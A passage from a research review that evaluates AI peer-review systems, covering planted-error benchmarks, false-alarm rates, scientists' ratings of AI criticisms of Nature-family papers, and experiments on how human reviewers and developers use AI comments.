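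| 5 AI papers | 90 | The GPT-5 checker (the only one tested) | 60% |

The similar percentages are partly a coincidence, because the researchers chose how difficult to make the errors. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly found nearly everything, so Litvak made the errors subtler over several rounds. If Litvak had kept the first set, the best score would have been close to 100.

None of the four studies gave the altered papers to human reviewers, so a score of 71% could be better or worse than an expert would achieve on the same paper in a normal amount of time.

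Language models also did most of the scoring. For one astrophysics paper, a member of Zubeldia's team judged 132 possible detections without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five cases, the models had counted a detection that the person rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

### Models, instructions and tools

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve systems. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. They also ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model run code, read files and download papers. The total detection rates were:

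| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5's detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini's in both fields. The long instructions narrowed that gap, mainly by helping the weaker models.

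Much shorter instructions gave most of the benefit. A 471-word version told the model to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, with a brief example of each. With this version, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. The instructions list the same kinds of error that the researchers planted, so they might help less with papers that contain other kinds.

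Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Its developers froze the tested version the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they couldn't have tuned it to those papers. It beat GPT-5.5 with the 471-word instructions by less than two percentage points in each field, well within the range of chance. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost about $2.41 per paper, while one model call with the long instructions took about two minutes and cost 55 cents on average.

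Tools helped only when the model used them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code with the long instructions wrote and ran 21 Python scripts. The share of errors it found was higher than for Claude without tools, by 12 percentage points for numerical errors and 16 points for mathematical errors. With the one-sentence request, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than Claude without tools. Tools made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer equations.

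Two small open models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field, even though both had learned from machine-learning papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public service, found 41% in astrophysics, the only field in which the researchers tested it. It reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, which put it at a disadvantage on longer ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the model mattered more than the system around it. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, found 33.0% inside the same system. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. This raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 67% to 83% for false claims and from 67% to 85% for flawed experiments, which readers can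 often spot only by comparing distant passages. For altered symbols and numbers in equations, the rate rose only from 46% to 47%.

Results also varied widely by field. The same combination found 92% of the errors in econometrics papers but 46% in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. Each field had only three papers in this comparison, so these differences are rough estimates.

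### Citation errors and omissions

In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 18% of them, but 73% to 80% of each other type of error. The blatant citation errors reversed the cited paper's conclusion or attributed an unrelated topic to it, yet the ten systems other than the two small open models found an average of only 24% of them.

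Finding such an error often requires reading the cited paper. Skepthical retrieves it as a fixed step, whereas Claude Code could have retrieved it but never did.

On the machine-learning papers, Claude and GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found about 58% of the citation errors without downloading anything, slightly more than Skepthical's 53%. Some of these errors were easier, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, but Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this explains only about a quarter of the improvement. The models had probably also learned the machine-learning literature better than the astrophysics literature. A new or obscure field would presumably be more like astrophysics, so a reviewer there would gain more from reading the cited papers.

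Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors in both fields. In astrophysics, this was mainly because it never selected the altered claim for checking. It checks up to ten important claims per paper, then up to three more that look suspicious. Checking every cited claim would probably find more errors, but it would cost more.

Omissions may be even harder to detect. When Litvak pooled every system's findings, they covered 93 of the 100 errors in the psychology papers. The other seven were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with the details of their pre-registration, a public plan filed before a study begins. No system flagged the removal, even though without this information a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that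 worked.

To find an omission, a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain and notice that part of it is missing, because there is no false sentence to find. Litvak compares the result with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying passages deleted from a document even when they had the original, which a reviewer of a real submission doesn't have.

But a reviewer that asked about everything a paper leaves out would demand unnecessary detail, because every paper leaves out most of what its authors did. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview as a public website, where users voted against 283 comments. A language model sorted those comments and classified 43 as demanding detail that the paper could reasonably omit. A checklist for each field might work better. For example, a reviewer could ask whether every psychology experiment reported all its measures,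 and request no other detail unless it was on the list.

Omissions are also hard to score. A paper without a pre-registration statement may describe an honest study, so a question about the missing statement is neither clearly correct nor clearly a false alarm. The seven misses show that some deletions are very hard to find, but not how often AI reviewers miss them, because Litvak doesn't give a separate detection rate for deletions.

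### False alarms per comment and per paper

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their twelve systems on the unaltered papers. A model picked out the comments that clearly claimed an error, and other models and programs decided which of those claims were false. In astrophysics, false alarms made up less than 9% of comments for every system except the two small open models. In machine learning, they made up less than 10% for six of the nine remaining systems and 11.5% to 22.7% for the other three, which were the models that had the long instructions but no tools.

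Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of comments about general issues. Mathematical comments made up half of all false alarms.

A low rate per comment can still mean that many papers receive a false alarm. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Only 2.8% were false, which is three comments. If they concerned three different papers, one paper in five received a false alarm. The table applies the same calculation to two other results from this benchmark and to the published papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked:

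| Reviewer and papers | Comments | False | Comments per paper | Papers with a false alarm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 106 | 3 | 7.1 | 3 of 15 |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 99 | 4 | 6.6 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 with one sentence, machine learning | 131 | 12 | 8.7 | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5 checker, published AI papers | 316 | 53 | 5.3 | 53 of 60 |

Skepthical's low false-alarm rates need some caution because its own mathematics module classified mathematics comments as true or false for every system in the benchmark. If the module misreads an equation, Skepthical may raise a false alarm that the same module then counts as correct, while another system's correct comment about that equation could count as false. Such errors could also distort the comparison with GPT-5.5. With the 471-word instructions, GPT-5.5 found nearly as many errors in astrophysics as Skepthical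 but had a false-alarm rate of 17.1%, largely because of mathematics comments.

For general issues, the three judging models often disagreed about whether a comment was false. The correlations between their votes ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for whether a review had found a planted error. No person checked the false-alarm verdicts.

#### Mistakes that experts confirmed

Bianchi and colleagues instead had people judge all 316 mistakes that their checker reported in 60 published AI papers. The judges confirmed 263, for a precision of 83.2%. On the 90 planted errors, the checker's recall was 60.0%. It found 67% of those in mathematics but only 54% of wrong references to equations, tables and figures.

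The researchers measured precision on papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, not on a random sample, so it could be higher or lower on other papers. They also judged the comments themselves, which is less convincing than a check by people who had no part in building the tool.

Their result is hard to reconcile with a false-alarm rate of 67% for mathematics comments. Across all 2,500 papers they ran through the checker, 54% of the reported mistakes concerned mathematics. If the share was similar among the 316, about 171 were mathematics comments, and even if these included all 53 false alarms, the rate would be only 31%. The checker's second GPT-5 call may have removed many false alarms, and the papers were different. The gap may also be partly due to people, rather than Skepthical's mathematics module, judging the comments.

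Many of the checker's false alarms came from unusual notation or from mistakes in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. In another, a paper clearly defined Z as a set of probabilities, but the checker took Z to mean something else, perhaps because other papers use the letter differently.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but some were severe. In a paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Another paper's theorem was false as stated, and the researchers constructed a counterexample. Both papers had passed peer review at ICLR.

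#### Why a comment can't be grounds for rejection

The checker reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 published papers, or 99.2%. A conference that rejected every paper the checker flagged would have rejected almost all of these papers, which reviewers at leading venues had accepted. Removing the false alarms wouldn't help much, because most papers contain some small mistake.

Other models give similar results. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models on articles from eight journals. Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of the articles from six of the journals. An informal check found that some of these reports were wrong and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

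A conference could instead act only on serious mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of those in the journal TMLR. But the checker's ratings often differed from the researchers'. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as serious and the researchers rated 86 as serious, but only 62 were in both groups. For instance, one paper relied on a false rule about multiplying matrices, which the checker rated as minor and the human reviewer rated as serious. People would still have to read the comments before rejecting a paper.

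#### More comments, more errors found

Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured false alarms on their test papers, but their results show that systems that comment more tend to find more errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and found 71 planted errors, or 14 per 100 comments. Reviewer3, a commercial service, made 125 comments and found 30 errors, or 24 per 100. With its extra reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and found 66 errors, or 9 per 100.

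Some of the other comments may have been correct, but an author who had to read 51 of them might overlook the most important one.

Pooling the reviews makes this worse. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Together the systems found 93 errors, but nobody has shown that a usable review could include them all.

### Planted errors and natural ones

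Some planted errors closely resemble real ones. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found a contradiction in a published paper, which gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Zubeldia and colleagues planted the same kind of contradiction. Google's Paper Assistant Tool found reversed inequalities in authors' drafts, and these are also easy to plant.

Other natural errors are harder to imitate, because an author's mistake often runs through the whole paper. If an editing program changes 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract, the correct number remains everywhere else, and a careful reader can find the contradiction without knowing astronomy. An astronomer who misunderstood how to count the galaxies would probably give the same wrong number throughout.

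The way Nguyen and colleagues selected errors may have added to this problem. One language model wrote the errors, and another kept only those for which it could find clear evidence in the paper. This removed many edits that weren't errors, but probably also some real errors that a language model would have trouble recognising. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the AI reviewers' detection rates too high. One of the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Most of the planted errors were therefore real, but they may not be typical.

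The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted almost equal numbers of each type, and on astrophysics papers GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 61% of the errors overall, including 18% of the citation errors and an average of 76% of the other types. Nobody knows what share of natural errors are citation errors. If half were, the overall rate would be 47%, and if only 5% were, it would be 73%.

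Litvak considers estimating the natural mix of errors from those that AI reviewers find in ordinary papers. If the reviewers catch 10% of planted errors of some type, real papers should contain about ten times as many of that type as they report. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper, of which about 3.9 would be real at a precision of 83.2%. By the same reasoning, these would be 60% of the total, so a paper would contain between six and seven mistakes. But this assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which is in doubt. Litvak also points out that the method can't estimate how common a type of error is if no system ever finds it.

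#### Tests on errors that authors admitted

Another approach is to collect real errors that someone has already found. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses 91 errors from 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' own authors. The most common were 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images and 18 mismatches between numbers in different parts of a paper. Zubeldia and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues edited only the papers' source text, so their tests contain no duplicated images.

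The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the 91 errors in an average run. Given four attempts, it found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but a high score on planted errors in text is still no evidence of how well a model finds errors in images.

The same study reported a precision of 6.1% for o3, which is probably much too low. Son and colleagues counted every comment as a false alarm unless it matched one of the acknowledged errors, and they thought a model was very unlikely to find others. But Bianchi and colleagues later confirmed an average of more than four mistakes per paper in their own sample.

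Newer models do much better on the mathematical errors in this collection. Jayaram and colleagues drew on it for the 29 known errors in their test of the Paper Assistant Tool, and a single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them. With the long instructions, the same model found 45% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 62% of those in machine learning papers, so the natural errors were about as easy to find as the planted ones. With the one-sentence request, Gemini found only 2% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning, so the instructions made a bigger difference than whether the errors were natural or planted.

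However, this comparison may be too favourable to AI reviewers. The natural errors were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, while about a third of the planted ones were deliberately subtle. Gemini's training data may also have included public notices about the faulty papers. And a collection of acknowledged errors includes only those that somebody noticed, so it can't show how well AI reviewers find mistakes that everyone else has missed.

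## Scientists' ratings of AI criticisms of Nature-family papers

Tests with known errors measure what AI reviewers miss, but are of little use for judging whether their other comments are right. In a May 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists instead judged every comment, spending 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI.

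### How the scientists rated each criticism

The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, and 73 of the 82 had appeared in *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the researchers collected the pre-review manuscript and up to three of the journal's published reviews, and split the reviews by hand into individual criticisms. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then each reviewed the same manuscript. The models could open its figures, supplementary files and code, and search the web except for the publishers' sites.

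The models had instructions to raise only significant issues and a limit of five criticisms, and they averaged 4.2. Human reviewers could list any number of small points.

A scientist who knew the paper's field rated each criticism for correctness, then significance, then evidence. Significance had three levels: significant, marginally significant (such as a typo) and too minor to belong in a review. Each criticism had to pass one rating to get the next, so Claude Opus 4.5's 96.5% for evidence excludes criticisms the scientists had rejected as wrong or too minor.

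Raters had to mark a criticism "incorrect" if they had any slight doubt, even about clarity. One rater thought a criticism's claims were fine but marked it incorrect because it relied on a paper published two years after the manuscript. The share of criticisms that were actually wrong is therefore probably somewhat lower than the share rated incorrect.

A second scientist rated all 908 criticisms of 27 papers. The two raters agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, on evidence in 88.0% and on significance in only 59.9%. The correctness figure overstates how reliable the ratings are, because two people who call almost everything correct will mostly agree by chance. Both raters called 36 criticisms incorrect, and they disagreed on another 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. The verdict on any single criticism is therefore unreliable,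 though averages over hundreds of them are still informative.

The AI criticisms had a fixed layout, so the raters could also tell which ones came from AI, and their general opinion of AI may have influenced the scores. Every paper had eventually passed peer review, so the results may not hold for weaker submissions. The models may also have seen the published papers and reviews in training. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the published version of one paper while reviewing its manuscript.

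### Less often correct, more often important

After rating the criticisms of a paper, each scientist picked the best and worst of its human reviews. Kim and colleagues used these as two points of comparison. They called a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Averaged over papers, the results were:

| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
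| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models were correct significantly less often than the top-rated human. GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than that person on the composite, while the other two models' scores did not differ significantly from that person's.

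The abstract's claim that all three models beat the lowest-rated human on every measure is also too strong. None of the differences in correctness was statistically significant, and Gemini scored slightly lower on evidence (89.5% against 89.7%). If ratings are pooled instead of averaged by paper, the lowest-rated humans were correct 86.0% of the time, more often than Claude (84.6%) and Gemini (82.6%).

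GPT-5.2 could make more mistakes than the best human and still lead on the composite because it made fewer minor points. The pooled ratings work out as follows for every 100 criticisms:

| Rating | GPT-5.2 | Top-rated human |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 13 | 6 |
| Correct but too minor for a review | 7 | 15 |
| Correct and marginally significant | 21 | 29 |
| Correct and significant | 59 | 50 |

The composite counts wrong and trivial criticisms as equally useless, but wrong ones take longer to handle. An author can fix a typo or skip a petty remark in a minute, but has to work out why a wrong criticism is wrong and write a reply.

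One way to score a reviewer is to give one point for each fully positive criticism, subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong one, and ignore the rest. On the pooled ratings, GPT-5.2 scores higher than the top-rated human if the penalty is below about 1.6 points. The right penalty is probably lower than that for an author checking a draft, but it could easily be higher for an editor who might reject a sound paper.

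These are also rates per criticism, and the top-rated humans wrote far more criticisms. They made about five fully positive ones per paper, while GPT-5.2 made between two and three. Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it also kept the AI reviewers from listing the small points that lower the human average.

The scientists were less impressed by the AI when they compared whole reviews. They thought GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the best human one on 48.6% of papers, Claude's on 32.1%, and Gemini's on 30.3%.

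### Overlap between reviewers

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms to see whether AI and human reviewers raised the same points. Two criticisms matched if they were about the same fault in the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and the researchers adjusted the results for its known error rates.

One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, roughly the same share as a second human reviewer did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the human criticisms, and 59% of the ones that the scientists had rated fully positive. The three also commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but often made a different objection.

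Of the AI criticisms, 26% were not made by any human reviewer. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, almost the same share as for the AI criticisms that human reviewers had also made, and 48% as fully positive. So about one AI criticism in eight was new and rated fully positive, or roughly one per AI reviewer for every two papers.

Some of the AI reviewers' best criticisms came from reading code. One paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch that took 800 measurements a second. Gemini found that the submitted code paused for half a second between measurements, which would allow only about two a second. The scientist who rated this criticism wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that if the code was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

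#### AI reviewers repeat one another

Different AI models reviewing the same paper made the same criticisms much more often than different human reviewers did. If one criticism is drawn at random from each of two reviewers of a paper, the criticisms match about 21% of the time when the reviewers are different AI models and about 3% of the time when they are different humans. The human figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0% to 7.7%.

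Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers make the same four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they make the same nine, only 9 of 81 pairs match, or 11%. The AI reviewers were therefore close to the maximum match rate that short lists normally allow, while the human reviewers, who averaged 8.8 criticisms, were at about a third of their maximum. After accounting for length, the difference is still large, but closer to threefold than sevenfold. The models also had identical instructions to pick the most important issues, which probably pushed them towards the same ones.

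*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper that compares human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026, also reports excessive agreement among AI reviewers, within and across papers. Agreement on what to report doesn't by itself show that AI reviewers miss the same faults.

Kim and colleagues then worked out what authors would receive from different mixes of reviewers, using 53 papers with three reviews of each kind:

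| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Fully positive and not repeated | Share of all criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 3.9 | 18% |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 3.5 | 21% |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 1.8 | 14% |

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI did not reduce the number of useful, distinct criticisms, and it gave the authors less to read. Replacing all three halved that number. The limit of five criticisms explains some of the drop, since the all-AI panel wrote half as many criticisms as the all-human panel and had nearly the same success rate. But a higher limit might also have produced more repetition.

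### Where the AI reviewers went wrong

The scientists could add comments to their ratings, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviews into 16 types of weakness.

The most common error, found in 54 comments, was not knowing what a subfield accepts as normal. In a paper on farming and biodiversity, the factors of interest in the statistical models explained between 5% and 36% of the variation. Claude called the models too weak to support global projections. The scientist rating this criticism replied that 36% is impressive in ecology.

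This kind of complaint doesn't always mean that the AI was wrong. A result can be impressive for ecology and still be a poor basis for predicting species losses across the world. Another scientist dismissed a statistical objection from GPT-5.2, saying that machine-learning researchers no longer care much about statistical rigour, but that does little to defend the paper. Experts may dislike an outsider's objection to their field's habits because they share those habits.

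In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that the AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution. The manuscript described that correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues blame the way the AI agents handle long material, which they summarise when they run out of room, losing details. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and it may not explain every case. For example, Gemini claimed that a paper on brain scanning left out its imaging methods, and the scientist thought it had overlooked them because they had no separate heading.

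The AI reviewers also inflated minor points. Scientists made 46 comments about harsh or unrealistic demands and another 16 about nitpicking. Reviewing a plasma physics paper, GPT-5.2 based one criticism on what the scientist took to be a typo in a figure caption, which gave a value as 1,000 instead of 100. The scientist thought pointing out the typo would have been enough.

Because comments were optional, these counts don't show how often each problem occurred. They also don't establish Kim and colleagues' claim that human reviewers don't share these weaknesses, because the team sorted only comments about AI reviews. One scientist noted that both Gemini and a human reviewer had failed to read the earlier work a paper relied on.

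### PeerReview Bench

To test newer models without more expert ratings, Kim and colleagues turned 78 of the papers into an automated benchmark called PeerReview Bench. Recall is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that an AI reviewer also makes. Precision is the share of the AI's own criticisms that a language model, acting as judge, considers fully positive. The scores for some of the reviewers were:

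| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 criticisms | 95% | 42% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 38% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 39% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77% | 35% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 32% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53% | 38% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 14% | 0.23 |

The limit was five criticisms in every row except the first. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Scores didn't improve steadily from one version to the next, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, apparently because it wrote fewer criticisms. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit to 15, its recall rose by more than half and its precision didn't fall.

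The recall figures don't give miss rates, because the benchmark lists only faults that human reviewers raised.

The precision figures are probably too high. The scientists had rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, but the automated judge passed 89%. The figures were 53% and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50% and 53% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers generated new reviews for the benchmark, so the criticisms weren't identical, but a difference of almost 30 points for the same model suggests that the judge is lenient. It also seems to be more lenient with some companies' models than with others, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

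The researchers have their own free reviewing service, CMU Paper Reviewer. Its *Expert Annotation Study* advertises a precision of 95.5%, against less than 60% for two rival services, with only 4.7 criticisms per paper. The 95.5% and the 4.7 come from different versions of the service. The version using GPT-5.4 had 95.5% precision but made 7.4 criticisms per paper, while the version using Claude Opus 4.7 made 4.7 criticisms per paper with 71.5% precision.

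An AI judge also filters AI criticisms poorly. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 remove any criticism that it didn't consider fully positive. For the panel of three AIs, this removed about 3.3 criticisms per paper, nearly half of which the scientists had rated fully positive. The share of criticisms that the scientists hadn't rated fully positive dropped only from 41% to 37%.

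## How human reviewers respond to AI comments

A person usually decides what to do with an AI reviewer's comments. The final review can be much better than those comments if the person discards the false alarms and finds the faults the AI missed. But someone who relies too heavily on the AI may produce a review that is no better than its comments, or worse than one they would have written alone.

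Reviewers can over-rely on AI by accepting wrong comments, looking for faults only where the AI points, or handing over the whole review. To measure how often people accept wrong comments, researchers need comments they know are wrong. To learn whether the AI narrows people's search, they need a comparison group without AI and a count of the faults each group found that the AI did not list. The best evidence that someone handed over a review would be a log of what the reviewer typed and copied. Without one, researchers depend on reviewers' own accounts or on software that detects AI-written text.

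### A controlled experiment with developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) compared how developers reviewed code with and without an AI review. The 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were working as developers. They reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had prepared six programs in both Java and Python and planted 48 faults in them. Most of the faults made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs, such as a converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers.

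Some reviews started from nothing and some from a review by GPT-4. Others started from a "perfect" review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote the perfect reviews themselves, had ChatGPT reword them, and told participants that they were automatically generated. The analysis covered 24 reviews in each condition:

| Average per review, unless stated | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
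|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review | Median of 50% | Median of 50% | Usually 100% |
| Time taken | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, so the experiment shows no time savings but doesn't establish that AI reviews slow people down. Even the perfect review took time to read and check against the code.

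Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept, on average, 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. The averages in the table give about 81%, and the 89% may be an average of the developers' individual percentages. The researchers didn't determine how many of GPT-4's comments were wrong, so neither figure shows that developers accepted wrong comments.

Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments called a method's logic sound and suggested explaining it better, although the code was already fairly clear. Reviewers with GPT-4's help therefore reported more minor issues, but not more of the planted faults, which were the most severe group.

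#### Where the developers looked

Together, the developers commented on 484 different lines without AI and 371 with GPT-4's reviews. A typical review covered about as many lines in both conditions, but developers given the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines, which lowered the total. On one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers with GPT-4's help raised three such issues.

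Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers focused on the places the AI had flagged. Some overlap in where they commented was inevitable, since everyone who reviewed a program with GPT-4's help started from the same comments and kept most of them. The researchers also compared where people commented, not where they looked, so a developer who read all the code and found nothing to add would be indistinguishable from one who read only the lines the AI had flagged.

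The planted faults provide a better test. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of them on average, and unaided developers found about half. If developers with GPT-4's help had also found half of the remaining 58%, their final reviews would have contained about 71%, but the actual median was 50%. Either the developers with GPT-4's help searched less than the unaided ones, or GPT-4 had already listed most of the faults they could find.

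Tufano and colleagues favour the first explanation. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) offers some support for it. The paper compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 real pull requests. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the humans but found only 10% of the issues the humans had raised. With so little overlap, developers should have had plenty to add to an AI review. But the overlap may be larger for short programs with planted faults than for real pull requests.

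The experiment was also too small to measure the effect of GPT-4's review precisely. The statistical model's estimate was no change in the odds of finding a planted fault, but its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about half to about twice the odds, so a substantial benefit or harm is still possible.

File order and existing comments also affect what reviewers notice. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment can therefore help reviewers notice related faults as well as distract them from unrelated ones.

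#### Newer evidence on code

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably list more of the planted faults. Developers could then beat unaided reviewers just by keeping its comments, as they did with the perfect review. It is less clear whether they would still search for the faults it missed. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still listed controlled studies of automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice too readily) as future work.

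Newer results on review time are more favourable to AI. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled test with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. That figure doesn't show whether the engineers missed more bugs. A review can be shorter because the AI explained the change well or because the reviewer stopped searching early.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of the developers who answered about AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed said they checked whether the comments were valid. Some of the developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) worried that false alarms would distract them from real issues. Neither study tested how well developers recognise a wrong comment.

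### AI-assisted reviews and paper scores

Many conference reviewers use AI on their own initiative. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, looked for the effects of this at ICLR 2024, which had 7,404 submissions and 28,028 reviews. They used GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged 1.7% of reviews from earlier years, nearly all written before ChatGPT existed, so they subtracted that share from the 2024 result. They estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews with AI assistance.

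The AI-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. The average difference was 0.14 points on a ten-point scale.

To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores matched. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and one AI-assisted review would be paired with a paper that had three human reviews, two of them with scores of 5 and 6. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with an AI-assisted review. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, it was 4.9 percentage points higher than the 73.6% rate for those with only human reviews.

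Russo Latona and colleagues interpret these differences as effects of AI assistance, but the reviewers chose whether to use AI. A reviewer who knew little about a paper's topic might be both more likely to ask an AI for help and more reluctant to give a low score. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't remove such differences between reviewers. GPTZero also can't show whether the AI supplied a review's arguments or only corrected its grammar. The study had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so the higher scores weren't necessarily wrong.

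#### A randomised test at ICML 2026

The ICML 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied Nature-family papers, avoids self-selection. It began with 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to let reviewers use language models to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to a policy that banned language models altogether.

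The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. The researchers also compared reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and received one at random. When one reviewer under each policy reviewed the same paper, their scores differed by an average of 0.002 points.

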